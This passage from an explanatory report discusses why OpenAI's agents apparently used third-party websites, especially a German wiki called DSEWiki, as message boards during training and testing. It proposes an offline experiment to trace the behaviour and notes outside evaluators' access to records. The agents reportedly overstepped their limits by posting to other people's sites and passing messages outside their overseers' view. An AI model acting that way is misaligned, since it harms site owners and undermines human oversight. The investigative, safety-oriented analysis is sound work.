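OpenAI has not publicly explained why its agents chose the site they did. Reuters reported on September 9 that the company had not explained how or why its agents used other people's websites as message boards. The European Commission confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI about the German wiki, according to Fortune (2026). On September 25, OpenAI said its review of agents' internet use during training and testing was still under way (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*).

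The public record therefore isn't enough to establish how many runs had the chance to post, which checkpoints they used, whether their results fed back into training, or what each agent had read before it first visited DSEWiki. OpenAI's logs may contain all of this. The agents' written reasoning could also show whether they searched for a place to post, recognised the wiki or came across it by accident.

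A new experiment could fill some of the gaps without touching real websites. OpenAI has stopped giving frontier models internet access during training and has built an offline collection of web pages for agents to use, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Researchers could add simulated wikis that accept posts, give solitary agents the original questions, and vary what the collection contains:

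- With the old posts left in, agents that had been copying should find DSEWiki and use it.
- With the old posts removed, those agents should seldom choose DSEWiki, but agents that had learned the address in training still should.
- With DSEWiki removed and several similar wikis added, agents limited mainly by their environment should spread across the alternatives.

Repeating this with earlier checkpoints would show when any preference for DSEWiki began. The isolation test would then use ten groups of 100 agents, with each group given its own copy of the collection and none of the old posts. If DSEWiki became the main board because agents copied an accidental find, different groups should settle on different wikis. If all ten settled on DSEWiki, something the groups shared, such as the weights or the task, must have favoured it.

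Outside researchers may soon be able to examine some of the necessary records. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. These organizations can receive checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, depending on what each evaluation needs. Their first assessments concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they may not cover why the agents chose this wiki.
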